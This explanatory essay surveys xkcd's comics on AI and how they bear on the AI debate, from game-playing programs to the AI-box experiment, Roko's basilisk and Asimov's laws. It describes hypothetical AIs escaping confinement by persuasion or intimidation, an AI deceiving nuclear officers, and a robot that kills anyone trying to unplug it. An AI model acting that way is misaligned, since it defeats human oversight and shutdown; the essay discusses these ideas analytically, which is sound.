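# xkcd's comics on artificial intelligence and their use in the AI debate

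## What is xkcd, and what has its author said about AI?

xkcd is a webcomic by Randall Munroe, an American physics graduate who began posting it in September 2005 and has drawn it full-time since late 2006. Its characters are stick figures, most strips are black and white, and a new one appears every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Much of the material comes from science, mathematics and programming. Munroe explains on the site that the name stands for nothing and has no pronunciation. Fans have named the recurring characters, including Cueball, who has a bare round head, and Megan, who has dark hair. Both appear in many of the AI strips.

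Each strip also has a title text, an extra line that appears when a reader points at the image. It is often a second joke, and it can change the first one. In *Machine Learning Captcha* (2228, November 2019), a website checks that visitors are human by asking them to click on photos of places where they would shelter from a robot uprising. In the "more likely" version given in the title text, they are asked to click on the people who look disloyal to some company or government. The threat is now whoever owns the robots, and a reader who sees only a copied image will miss that change.

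Fans transcribe and explain every strip, including its title text, on an unaffiliated wiki called explain xkcd. The wiki is useful for checking exact wording, but its explanations are readers' guesses, and some are wrong.

Munroe publishes the comic under a Creative Commons licence (Attribution-NonCommercial 2.5), which lets anyone copy and share a strip but not sell it. He tells bloggers that they need no permission, even if their blogs carry advertising, and each strip's page gives an address for embedding the image. A lecturer can therefore put a strip about neural networks on a slide without paying or asking. In *Randall Munroe of xkcd*, the language podcaster Mignon Fogarty recalled putting his "affect" and "effect" strip on her own site for this reason. In April 2021 a forum user, halheinrich (2021), posted a strip in *XKCD comic on AI*, on the discussion board of a Harvard course on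 machine learning for very small devices. In *13 posts tagged “xkcd”*, the programmer Simon Willison marked the tenth birthday of the strip *Tasks*. The licence removes the usual obstacle to sharing, but it can't be the whole explanation for the comic's spread, since plenty of free comics go unread.

Many of the AI strips are about machine learning, which means building a program by adjusting its numbers to fit examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A neural network is a machine learning program made of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

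Munroe came to these subjects from robotics. He has a physics degree from Christopher Newport University in Virginia, with a minor in mathematics and computer science, he told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in its *Q&A* (2019). His undergraduate project was on robotic navigation. He then built robots at NASA's Langley Research Center until 2006, when, according to explain xkcd's *Randall Munroe*, the agency ran out of money to renew his contract. A 2013 speaker's biography, Øredev's *randall munroe*, lists "training computers to beat humans at Rock-Paper-Scissors" among the things he enjoys. Most of this practical experience dates from before neural networks came to dominate the field.

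### The robot apocalypse article

Munroe's longest statement about dangerous machines in his own voice is *Robot Apocalypse*, a 2012 article on What If?, the blog where he gives serious answers to absurd questions. A reader had asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. Munroe says he is "by no means an expert", but he lists his experience and concludes from it that the revolution would end quickly, because robots "never, ever work right."

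He assumes that technology does not advance and that every existing machine gets new instructions to attack people. He then goes through the machines type by type, asking what each could reach and what it could do there.

Laboratory robots would crash into the door. The few that got through would mostly end up in a bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser. Phones could vibrate themselves off tables onto people's toes. Factory robots are strong but bolted to the floor, so people could walk away from them. Military drones come closest to the film version. He concedes they would be "pretty dangerous", but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck behind hangar doors.

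Most cars are parked, and in 2012 a car without a driver could only accelerate blindly. To estimate how many are moving, Munroe divides the three trillion miles that Americans drive in a year by an average speed of 30 miles per hour, which gives 100 billion hours of driving. A year has about 8,770 hours, so roughly 11 million cars are moving at any moment, which he rounds to ten million. Their occupants would be in danger, but they would still have a parking brake and a steering wheel with a mechanical linkage. He expects many casualties, but not enough to be decisive.

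The tone changes with the last item, the nuclear arsenal. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers carry and display, and in this scenario the computers "can lie". Some officers would refuse a false order and some would obey it. Munroe argues that whether the machines would use the weapons depends on their motive. Machines that wanted only to destroy humanity might not care what happened next, but machines that wanted to take over would have to survive, and nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that wreck electronics. Computers and people also tend to be in the same places, so an attack on one hits the other. He ends by asking whether the machines have ever played tic-tac-toe, an allusion to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer learns from that game that nuclear war has no winner.

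Parts of the premise are now out of date, starting with doors. In *Robots* (1955, February 2018), Cueball and Megan watch a video of a Boston Dynamics robot opening one. A commenter on explain xkcd's page for the comic fairly pointed out that the door had a lever handle and that a doorknob, which Munroe had mentioned in 2012, would be harder. Cars have advanced further. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so a car without a human at the wheel can do more than accelerate blindly.

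Factory work is a harder test. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. "Never, ever" is therefore no longer an accurate description of robots. But this was a proof of concept, someone would still have to deal with one failure in every 25 attempts, and a production line is easier for a robot than a corridor full of rubber thresholds.

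Munroe's conclusion that a robot uprising would be limited holds up better than his premise that robots are clumsy, at least for the machines of 2012. Bolts, fuel and the number of armed robots in storage would have limited the uprising even if every robot had worked perfectly. But clumsiness would not prevent the worst case in his article, the nuclear scenario, because the machines there don't need to walk, grip or see anything. They only need to show a false message to a person who believes it. Citing the article as a roboticist's reassurance about AI leaves out this scenario, as early coverage more or less did. Gizmodo's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out* presented his robotics background as his qualification, called the uprising "pretty innocuous", and described killer appliances and cars without mentioning the missiles.

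Munroe also excluded technological progress from consideration at the start, so the article contains no forecast. He wrote that technology was constantly improving and that there was "a long way to go". That was a reasonable view of robots in 2012, but we can infer little from it about what he would think of a chatbot.

### What he has said in interviews

Munroe has said very little about large language models. He gave no opinion on AI, chatbots or generated art in five long interviews from 2019 to 2024.

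Most of that silence is easy to explain, since he was promoting books about hypothetical physics and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. The IEEE Spectrum interview dates from 2019. The other early ones are from the last months of 2022, when *What If? 2* came out, and in them he comes close to discussing AI twice. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, on the podcast Mindscape, that he had learned to use a language-processing library to find Wikipedia titles that fit the rhythm of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles theme. In TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022), the host mentioned the "artificial intelligence revolution" in the introduction, but Munroe talked about hardware. He explained that a machine with a minimal set of operations can solve any problem that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, so a smartphone made of vacuum tubes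 is possible in principle and would cover a couple of city blocks. The theory is sound, but it doesn't show whether he thinks a computer could reason, or whether anyone should worry if it did.

The fifth interview is more informative because it came two years after ChatGPT's release. In November 2024 the Union of Concerned Scientists (2024) asked him why he was concerned. He mentioned the unimaginable scale of time and space, then "the normal" worries of any scientist, and then talked at length about climate change. When asked earlier what excited him about the future, he chose exoplanets and geology. He didn't mention AI in either answer, so neither supports placing him on a side in the AI debate. The omission is also weak evidence that he thinks AI is unimportant, since people answer such questions with whatever is on their minds that day.

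The strips themselves are weak evidence of Munroe's opinions. Cueball and Megan are characters, and he may not believe the punchlines he gives them. Even strips in the first person can mislead. The fans at explain xkcd think he has probably practised few if any of the hobbies in his series *My Hobby*. In the conversation with Fogarty, he discussed a word he had made up for a strip, which Wikipedia editors fought over because some thought it deserved an article. He thought it did not, because he had only defined it "within the fictional world of the comic". He has also told the magazine Slate that he believes in "the death of the author", the idea that a writer's intentions don't settle what a text means. He is therefore unlikely to step in when someone uses a strip for an argument he would reject.

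Munroe has identified some strips that express his own views. He told Carroll that he drew the one about staying up late because "someone is wrong on the internet" partly to "call myself out". He spent about two years on his long chart of the Earth's temperature since the last ice age, with help from scientists, and described it to the Union of Concerned Scientists as a way of showing people what worries him without lecturing them. When he wants people to rely on a strip, as with the chart, he researches and checks it and backs it up in what he says elsewhere. He does not vouch for any AI strip that way in these interviews, so the safest reading of a line in one is that he found the thought funny or interesting enough to draw. The title text is slightly closer to his own voice, since no character speaks it, but it is usually a joke too.

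There is also reason to be cautious about treating Munroe as an authority. He said in the TED interview that mentioning obscure details in the comic led people to assume he knew everything about every field he drew, "which is absolutely not true".

### From Cleverbot to ChatGPT

The early AI strips are about machines that talk. *Turing Test* (329, October 2007) takes its title from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which an examiner exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine. Munroe's version also tests the examiner. It gives extra credit for convincing him that he is a computer, and he is already starting to wonder who he is.

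*AI* (948, September 2011) concerns a real program, Cleverbot, which recorded what its users typed and reused their lines as replies. Researchers at Cornell University had connected two copies and filmed the conversation, in which one of them announced that it was a unicorn. The transcript at explain xkcd's *948* has Cueball dismissing the program as "clumsily sampling a huge database of lines people have typed". Megan sums up the state of the art: computers can play chess and drive across a desert, but can't manage five minutes of normal conversation. She wonders whether someone has built an attendee of Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. The title text adds that both react badly to showers. (The wiki's explanation traces the chat to a stream of two Google Home speakers, a product that Google first sold in 2016. This is the sort of error to watch for there.)

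Cueball's description of Cleverbot was right, but it would not fit a large language model, which composes its reply piece by piece from numbers fixed in training instead of looking up a stored line. Megan's summary was fair in 2011 but is now out of date, since people expect a chatbot to manage at least five minutes of ordinary conversation. In 2023, one reader commented under the wiki's entry that the strip came from an era before "actually clever AI", and another replied within hours, asking for a definition of "clever".

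After that the subject of the strips moved roughly as the field did:

- **2007 to 2011:** programs that imitate conversation, in *Turing Test*, and *AI*.
- **2012:** games, which *Game AIs* (1002) ranks by how hard they are for computers.
- **2014:** vision, in *Tasks* (1425), where an app has to recognise a bird.
- **2017:** neural networks and how people train them, in *Machine Learning* (1838).
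- **2018:** robots and the people who command them, in *Robots*, and *Robot Future* (1968).
- **2022 onwards:** superintelligence, in a strip that explain xkcd's *2635* reads as a joke about machines taking after their researchers, and chatbots, in *Disclaimer*.

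## How have its jokes about what computers cannot do held up?

xkcd's *Difficulty of Various Games for Computers* is a chart that Munroe posted in January 2012 under the title *Game AIs* (1002). It ranks 20 games from easy to hard for computers, in four bands. Computers play the games in the first band perfectly. In the second, which runs from Scrabble to chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!, they can beat top humans. In the third they "still lose to top humans (but focused R&D could change this)". In the last they may never outplay humans.

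The first band contains the solved games, meaning someone has computed the result of perfect play. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to solve by labelling every finished board as a win, a loss or a draw, then working backwards. A position is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one, and otherwise drawn. This gives the program the best move for every position and shows that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

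Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, far too many to label one by one. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta solved it by labelling every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searching forward from the opening, along only the lines needed to settle the result, until they reached labelled positions. The result is again a draw. Their program can always avoid losing from the start of a game, but it may not have the right move for an odd position that sensible play would never reach. That is why the chart lists checkers as solved only "for starting positions".

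Munroe was also careful with the second band, where he gives two dates for chess: the first win by a computer against a top human (10 February 1996) and the last win by a human against a top computer (21 November 2005). explain xkcd's *Game AIs* identifies the games as Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov and Ruslan Ponomariov against the program Fritz. The games were nearly ten years apart, and Kasparov went on to win the 1996 match, so a single loss didn't mean that humans could no longer beat top computers.

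### The four games people were still winning

The chart lists StarCraft, poker, Arimaa and Go in the third band, in increasing order of difficulty. Arimaa was the first of the four at which computers beat top human players. The computer engineer Omar Syed invented it in 2002, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, as a game that would be easy for a child to learn but hard for a computer to play well. It uses a chess set, and a player may take up to four steps in a turn, so a typical position allows thousands of possible turns, compared with a few dozen in chess. Arimaa's website advertised a prize of at least $10,000 for writing a program that could beat three chosen human players by 2020. The organisers expected people to stay ahead for many years.

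David Wu's program Sharp won the prize on 18 April 2015. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu gives the score as seven wins and two losses, and credits a more selective search and better judgement of positions. The "focused R&D" was largely one person's persistence, as Sharp had been entering tournaments since 2008, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *David J. Wu*.

In January 2016 a reader of explain xkcd called it "misleading at best" to say that computers were close to beating the top Go players. Other readers pointed out that AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, had just beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and the first reader conceded. In Seoul that March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A reader in MetaFilter's *Tic-Tac-Toe, 1952; Checkers, 1994; Chess, 1997; Go, 2016* (2016)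 quoted DeepMind's account of the training. DeepMind first trained its network on 30 million moves from expert games, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself.

In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, finishing about $1.8 million in chips ahead after 120,000 hands. The wiki explain xkcd still says that humans are ahead in the more popular games with more players, but this has been out of date since 2019, when Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at a six-player table over 10,000 hands. Both programs bluffed, although the wiki describes such programs as "highly vulnerable to bluffing". They didn't read anyone's face, but had learned by playing against themselves how often a bluff is profitable.

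StarCraft, a war game played in real time, is the doubtful case. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. Those games used one map and one of the three factions, and the program could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. A version without this advantage lost a live game to one of the same professionals. By October 2019 a later version could play all three factions under tighter limits and ranked above 99.8% of players on the public ladder. But readers of explain xkcd noted that Serral, one of the world's best players, beat it "pretty decisively", and that it sometimes trapped its tanks in its own base. The chart's "still lose to top humans" therefore remained true of AlphaStar, at least.

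So computers mastered the games in almost the reverse of Munroe's order. One likely reason is that players can see the whole board in Arimaa and Go, but only part of the game in poker and StarCraft. A reader made a similar point in MetaFilter's *The spectrum of Human-Computer competition* (2012) on the day the strip appeared, arguing that poker belonged nearer the hard end than Go because players almost never know the full state of the game.

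Munroe wrote that focused research could change the third band, and it did, so these matches don't prove the strip wrong, although people sometimes cite them that way. The strip's ranking within that band was poor.

The label on the second band needs a qualification, because in 2024 a program could be stronger than any human in ordinary play and still lose in ways that a decent amateur would not. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested KataGo, a very strong Go program that Wu wrote after Sharp. Researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe until the attacker captures it. Wu had already trained KataGo against such attacks, but a new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After he added the new positions to the training, another attacker won 56% of its games against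 the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched some 65,000 positions a move. The shapes involved are "all easy for a human to navigate correctly". Later versions may no longer have this weakness.

### Games with hidden or changing rules

Two of the four entries in the last band aren't contests of skill. Dice decide everything in Snakes and Ladders, so no computer can outplay a human at it, and no human can outplay a computer. Seven Minutes in Heaven is a teenage party game in which two people go into a closet, and nobody wins it. (The title text names a human champion anyway: Ken Jennings, the Jeopardy! player who had lost to IBM's Watson the year before.)

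Mao and Calvinball are more interesting because between them they require a player to discover rules, adapt when the rules change and invent new ones. In the card game Mao, nobody explains the rules to newcomers, who have to work them out from the penalties they receive, and the winner of each round adds a new rule. In Calvinball, from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, players make up the rules as they go and never use the same ones twice.

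Computers have made rapid progress on discovery. In March 2026 ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that builds tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. Humans scored 100% and the best AI models 0.26%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation says it had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December the best score in the standard set-up was 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

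*Witness* (2026) measured how much of the difficulty of games with hidden rules lies in finding the rules. It tested models on eight such games, giving them either a card stating the rules or general advice of the same length. With the card, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs and scored 97.8, 34.1 points more than with the advice, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rules. The much weaker Qwen3.8-27B gained one point, to 10.1, and could hardly play the games even with the rules.

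Of these tests, the most similar to Mao is Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a secret rule about which cards they may play. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 leading models play it. According to Hugging Face's description, on each turn the model sees which cards the rule has accepted and rejected, plays another, and decides whether to risk guessing the rule. A good player also has to judge when there is enough evidence, so Louapre rated the models on a scale from overcautious to reckless.

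Mao is harder than Eleusis in one respect, because its secret rules aren't always about cards and a new player doesn't know where to look for them. When a reader of explain xkcd suggested that a program could easily learn Mao from its penalties, another answered that the rules can cover how a player sits, what a player says, or what everyone must do when somebody plays a king. Regular groups also reuse their favourite rules, which rewards experience, and the evidence on learning from experience is less favourable to AI. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little sign of improving.

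Invention is harder to test. One fan thought Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move, belonged even further down Munroe's chart. *NomicLaw* (2025) had language models propose, justify and vote on rules in a game of this kind. The models could take part, though some of their rules were malformed or inconsistent. The study did not check whether they proposed different ideas or reworded one another's, which is the most important question in judging a Calvinball player.

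It is also unclear what beating someone at Calvinball would mean. Hobbes reports scores such as "Q to 12". If the players can change what counts as winning at any moment, no result can show that one player has outplayed the other, so the chart's "never" cannot be disproved, for much the same reason as with Snakes and Ladders. One MetaFilter reader disagreed with Munroe and thought computers were already ahead, because Windows and Mac OS had been changing the rules on him for years.

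By 2016 readers were already taking comfort in the games at the bottom of the chart. "When a computer can beat me at Calvinball, then I'll worry," one wrote in the MetaFilter thread on AlphaGo. Munroe had made fun of that habit in *Reassuring* (1263, September 2013). Megan says that computers will soon win at Go, and Cueball can only suggest that humans are still better at inventing reassuring parables about what humans are better at. Megan has a script that writes thousands of them a second. In Language Log's *Reassuring parables*, a linguist who had worked on speech recognition replied that anyone who tries to get computers to do skilled work can supply more such parables, and that people who try to get humans to do it have a few stories too. *Computers vs Humans* (1875), in which the contest has moved on to being too cool to care, followed in August 2017, three months after AlphaGo beat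 the world's top-ranked player.

### Birds, parks and what counts as easy

*Tasks* (1425, September 2014) is about software in general and has aged differently. Cueball wants an app that checks whether a user took a photo in a national park. Ponytail, a programmer, says this will take a few hours, since the app only has to compare the phone's recorded location with a map of park boundaries. Cueball also wants the app to check whether the photo shows a bird. Ponytail says she will need "a research team and five years" for that.

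The title text says that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, once gave a couple of undergraduates a summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera, and that half a century later people were still working on it. The explain xkcd page on *Tasks* traces the story to MIT's Summer Vision Project of 1966. Minsky gave the job to one undergraduate, Gerald Jay Sussman, and several others seem to have joined him. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert drafted the plan. One reader doubts that Minsky assigned the project. Munroe's version is simplified, but the schedule did allow a single summer, and the comic appeared 48 years later, which is close to half a century.

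The photo site Flickr responded to the strip within about a month with a web page called Park or Bird, which performed both tasks. Its engineers had spent "the last year or so" training a program to recognise more than 1,000 kinds of thing, and birds were among the things it recognised best.

They used a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors across the whole picture so that it can find a beak anywhere in it. The first layer responds to short lines, corners and arcs. Later layers combine these into simple shapes such as circles, then into eyes and beaks, and then into heads and wings. The detectors form as the network trains on millions of images. The top layer summarises the picture as a short list of numbers, and more than 1,000 separate classifiers, including one for "bird", each turn that list into a yes or no.

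Ponytail's five-year estimate was reasonable for a programmer starting from nothing in 2014, though it soon became outdated. Flickr's research team needed about one year, but it was building on decades of other people's work on vision. Flickr conceded that there was "room for improvement", and a fan reported that the site had trouble with Big Bird.

A reader of explain xkcd made a sharper objection, to the strip's generally accepted claim that looking up a location is easy. It is easy only because the United States spent billions of dollars on navigation satellites, whose clocks need corrections from relativity, and because many people have drawn the maps. Programmers call a task easy once somebody else has solved it, and by that standard recognising a bird is now easy too.

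Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, agreed that the bird check had gone "from PhD-level to trivially easy". He thought the comic's main idea still held, because it takes long experience to tell easy problems from hard ones, and that language models had made this harder. The models were "terrible at maths", which nobody expects of a computer, and they were attracting newcomers who had no sense of which problems were hard. One newcomer could not understand why a small app that the chatbot Claude had written for him couldn't analyse images when Claude itself could. The app couldn't do so because a security setting stopped it from contacting the model.

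His mathematics example is now as outdated as the one about the bird, but the lesson still holds, and a case from 2026 supports it better than his own example did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, yet did badly at ARC-AGI-3's simple puzzle games. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official set-up. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them, and it solved all six levels of that game.

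Ponytail knew which of her two tasks was hard, but OpenAI's staff could not tell at first whether their model was failing because the games were too hard for it or because of how they had connected it to them. Someone who tries a task once on a chatbot and concludes that AI can't do it may be blaming the model for a problem with how they used it.

The premise of some jokes about computing no longer holds. In *Scientist Tech Help* (2341, August 2020), technical people imagine that scientists need algorithms to find deep patterns in complex data, but the scientists really want to know how to get graphs from a Polaroid into Excel, because wasps have infested their lab and they have had to photograph their equipment through the window. In *Revisiting Toombs*, the programmer Jason McIntosh (2026) returned to the strip five years after using it to illustrate a post about his early work with biologists.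 He now thinks that in both cases the scientists would skip the technical people, attach their data or their Polaroids to a short prompt, and get a pretty good answer from an AI. He didn't try it, but people in 2026 ordinarily ask chatbots to read numbers off a photographed graph.

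## What do the strips say about dangerous AI, and how did people who study the risk respond?

Progress in AI has settled many of Munroe's jokes about what computers can't do, but his jokes about dangerous machines are harder to check because they are about what such machines would want and who would own them. One of these comics, *AI-Box Experiment* (number 1450, 2014), started an argument among people who worry about AI, though the argument had little to do with the comic's main joke.

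### The AI that liked its box

An AI box is a proposed safeguard for a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human. The AI's keepers would cut it off from everything except conversation with them, so they could use its answers without letting it do anything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has spent most of his career arguing that such an AI could wipe out humanity, thought the AI would talk its keepers into letting it out.

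Some people told Yudkowsky that nothing could persuade them to let an AI out, so he tested the claim. He played the AI and a sceptic played the gatekeeper, and they typed messages to each other for two hours. To win, the gatekeeper only had to keep refusing. According to the web page *AI-Box Experiment*, the first game took place in March 2002. Nathan Russell would have won $10 by refusing, but he let the AI out. Yudkowsky later said that he had won three of his five games.

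The sceptics had said this could never happen, so even one success counts against them. If a human can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to open the box by typing, a superintelligence might do it reliably. But the players agreed to keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what worked. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), by a LessWrong reader, quotes Yudkowsky's assurance that he used no clever trick: "I just did it the hard way." The rules also stopped him from offering the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world. Still, a real gatekeeper would have more to fear than a player who knows that opening the box can't hurt anyone, and might also have more to gain.

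In the strip, Cueball explains all this to Black Hat, a recurring character who enjoys causing trouble. Black Hat says "Cool. Let's open it", and shakes the AI out of its box before it has said anything. The AI, a small glowing star, says it liked the box and wants to go back. Black Hat refuses. The star flares, the panel goes dark, the AI repeats its demand in enormous letters, and he gives in. The AI overcomes its keeper, as Yudkowsky predicted, but it does so more by fright than by argument, and its aim is to get back into the box.

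Black Hat is the more serious part of the joke, because a box only works if everyone who can reach it wants it shut. Yudkowsky's test assumed a gatekeeper who wanted to keep it shut. Companies now connect AI agents to the internet on purpose because this makes the agents more useful.

As explain xkcd's *1450* points out, some researchers have proposed building an AI that, like the one in the strip, prefers to stay in its box. This "oracle" would want only to stay put and answer questions, a goal that might be much easier to write down than everything people value. But wanting to stay in the box doesn't make an AI harmless. In the LessWrong thread about the strip, FiftyTwo's *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), one reader realised that this AI might still want to take over the universe to make sure nobody ever took it out. Yudkowsky agreed, and called an oracle that manipulates outside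 events for this purpose "not a very good Oracle design". Another reader predicted that the comic's AI would soon come out for ten minutes and arrange the end of all life on Earth. A third thought it had already done so during its outing in the comic.

### Roko's basilisk

Most of the thread was about the title text, whose narrator is working on a superintelligence that will torment "everyone who failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as early as possible, since it could do so much good. It might therefore punish anyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko meant this as a reason not to build that kind of AI. The argument is named after the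 basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposedly dangerous.

Other users mostly rejected Roko's argument, according to LessWrong's wiki. By the time the AI exists, people have either given the money or kept it, so punishing them would use resources without changing what they did. Anyone who makes a policy of ignoring such threats also gives the AI no reason to make them. Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. He later said he had thought the argument was wrong but feared that some variant might work. He also said he saw no benefit to anyone in reading it.

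The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the idea famous. It also removed the refutations, so curious people went to RationalWiki, a sceptics' site hostile to LessWrong. Editors there had taken the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument. The site's article *Roko's basilisk* says that distressed LessWrong readers also wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help because they couldn't discuss their fears on the forum.

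The strip gave Yudkowsky a chance to explain himself to a large new audience, and by most accounts in the thread he wasted it. He posted a reply to xkcd readers on Reddit. One LessWrong user complained that it spent twelve paragraphs on RationalWiki, which nobody there had brought up. Moderators removed the reply under their "Be nice" rule and later restored an edited version. Another LessWrong reader suggested that he admit to overreacting and then compare the basilisk to Schrödinger's cat, as a strange story with serious theory behind it. Another wanted to sell plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's research institute. Someone else was annoyed with Munroe for introducing thousands of people to the AI box alongside a far more speculative idea that he had told them to mock.

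That last complaint seems fair, because the box argument and the basilisk are separate, and a reader learns nothing about the box argument by laughing at the basilisk.

It is unclear how much the strip added to the basilisk's fame. Slate had already called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" four months before the strip. A reader of the thread asked whether LessWrong's traffic had jumped, but nobody produced a figure. The idea did keep spreading. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video, and a programmer in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* used the argument in 2018 to justify working on an AI.

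The "Roko's Basilisk people" Munroe mocked were probably a small part of the LessWrong forum. In a 2016 survey of its current and former users, 79.4% of about 1,600 respondents said the basilisk had never made them anxious. Another 11.8% said it had, but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may be off, and being anxious about an argument is different from accepting it.

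### Machines that take after their makers

Munroe returned to the idea of an AI confined to a box in the title text of xkcd's *Isolation* (1601, November 2015). There, by 2060, the superintelligence that talks its way out is old-fashioned, and its successors are too absorbed in their own simulations to notice that they are in boxes.

In *Superintelligent AIs* (2635, June 2022), three superintelligent AIs hover over Cueball and Megan, all lecturing at once. One explains what Turing really meant by his test. Another supposes that the AI in the box told the human something. The third describes a trolley problem with three tracks. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. According to the caption, AI researchers made these machines, so nobody should have been surprised.

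The title text reverses a line from *Jurassic Park*, saying that the scientists were so busy asking whether they should that they never asked whether they could. This was an unfair description of AI research in 2022. OpenAI had been selling access to its language model GPT-3 for two years, and it released ChatGPT five months after the strip. The caption has held up better, because language models learn from text that people have written, including text about boxed AIs. explain xkcd reports that someone asked a version of GPT-3 to finish the speakers' sentences, and it wrote that the AI in the box told the human "there was no AI in the box".

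### Asimov's laws in the wrong order

*The Three Laws of Robotics* (1613, December 2015) is the strip with the most direct lesson for people who design AI. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

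Munroe shortens these to "don't harm humans", "obey orders" and "protect yourself", and works through all six ways of ranking them. The outcomes below follow the transcript in explain xkcd's *1613*.

| | First priority | Second | Third | What Munroe draws | His label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't harm | Obey | Protect yourself | A note: see Asimov's stories | Balanced world |
| 2 | Don't harm | Protect yourself | Obey | A rover refuses to explore Mars because it would die there | Frustrating world |
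| 3 | Obey | Don't harm | Protect yourself | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |
| 4 | Obey | Protect yourself | Don't harm | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |
| 5 | Protect yourself | Don't harm | Obey | A factory robot will build cars but will vaporise anyone who tries to unplug it | Terrifying standoff |
| 6 | Protect yourself | Obey | Don't harm | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |

The killbot hellscape appears in exactly the three rankings that put obedience above not harming people. In a strict ranking, a lower rule counts only where the higher ones leave the robot a choice. If obedience ranks higher, an order to kill overrides the rule against harm, and someone will eventually give that order. The position of self-protection changes the details of the war but doesn't prevent it. In the other three rankings, the robot refuses to kill on command, and the position of self-protection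 determines whether it is helpful, useless or menacing. One reader of the wiki concluded that in the hellscapes "evil humans are 100% to blame".

Researchers call the wider problem value specification, which means stating what an AI should aim at, and in what order of priority, so that following the statement gives the result people want. The strip shows in six pictures that three sensible rules lead to disaster when they are in the wrong order.

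A strict ranking also has a problem. Someone is always in danger, so a robot that took Asimov's first law literally would be too busy rescuing people to obey any orders. Munroe avoids this by leaving out the clause about allowing harm through inaction. Asimov himself didn't always treat the laws as a strict ranking. In his story *Runaround*, a robot with an unusually strong drive to protect itself is given a casually worded order to fetch something from a dangerous place, and it ends up circling at the distance where the drive and the order balance.

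The strip also assumes that a robot knows what harm is. In Asimov's *Liar!*, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took up the problem for real software in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). In their example, someone tells a program to free up disk space, and it obeys by deleting irreplaceable files. Nothing in its instructions marked the loss as harm.

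Their answer was to let people list conditions for the program to respect as it plans. The program may never violate a "don't-disturb" condition, such as the existence of a file that has no backup. It may temporarily violate a "restore" condition, such as a file being uncompressed, but must restore it before finishing. These conditions define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, but they leave the person writing the list with the difficulty of thinking of everything worth protecting.

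Developers still rank the values they give their models. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (October 2026) sets out five values for its models. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neither OpenAI nor Munroe makes the comparison, but at first sight this looks like the third row of the table, with obedience ranked above avoiding harm.

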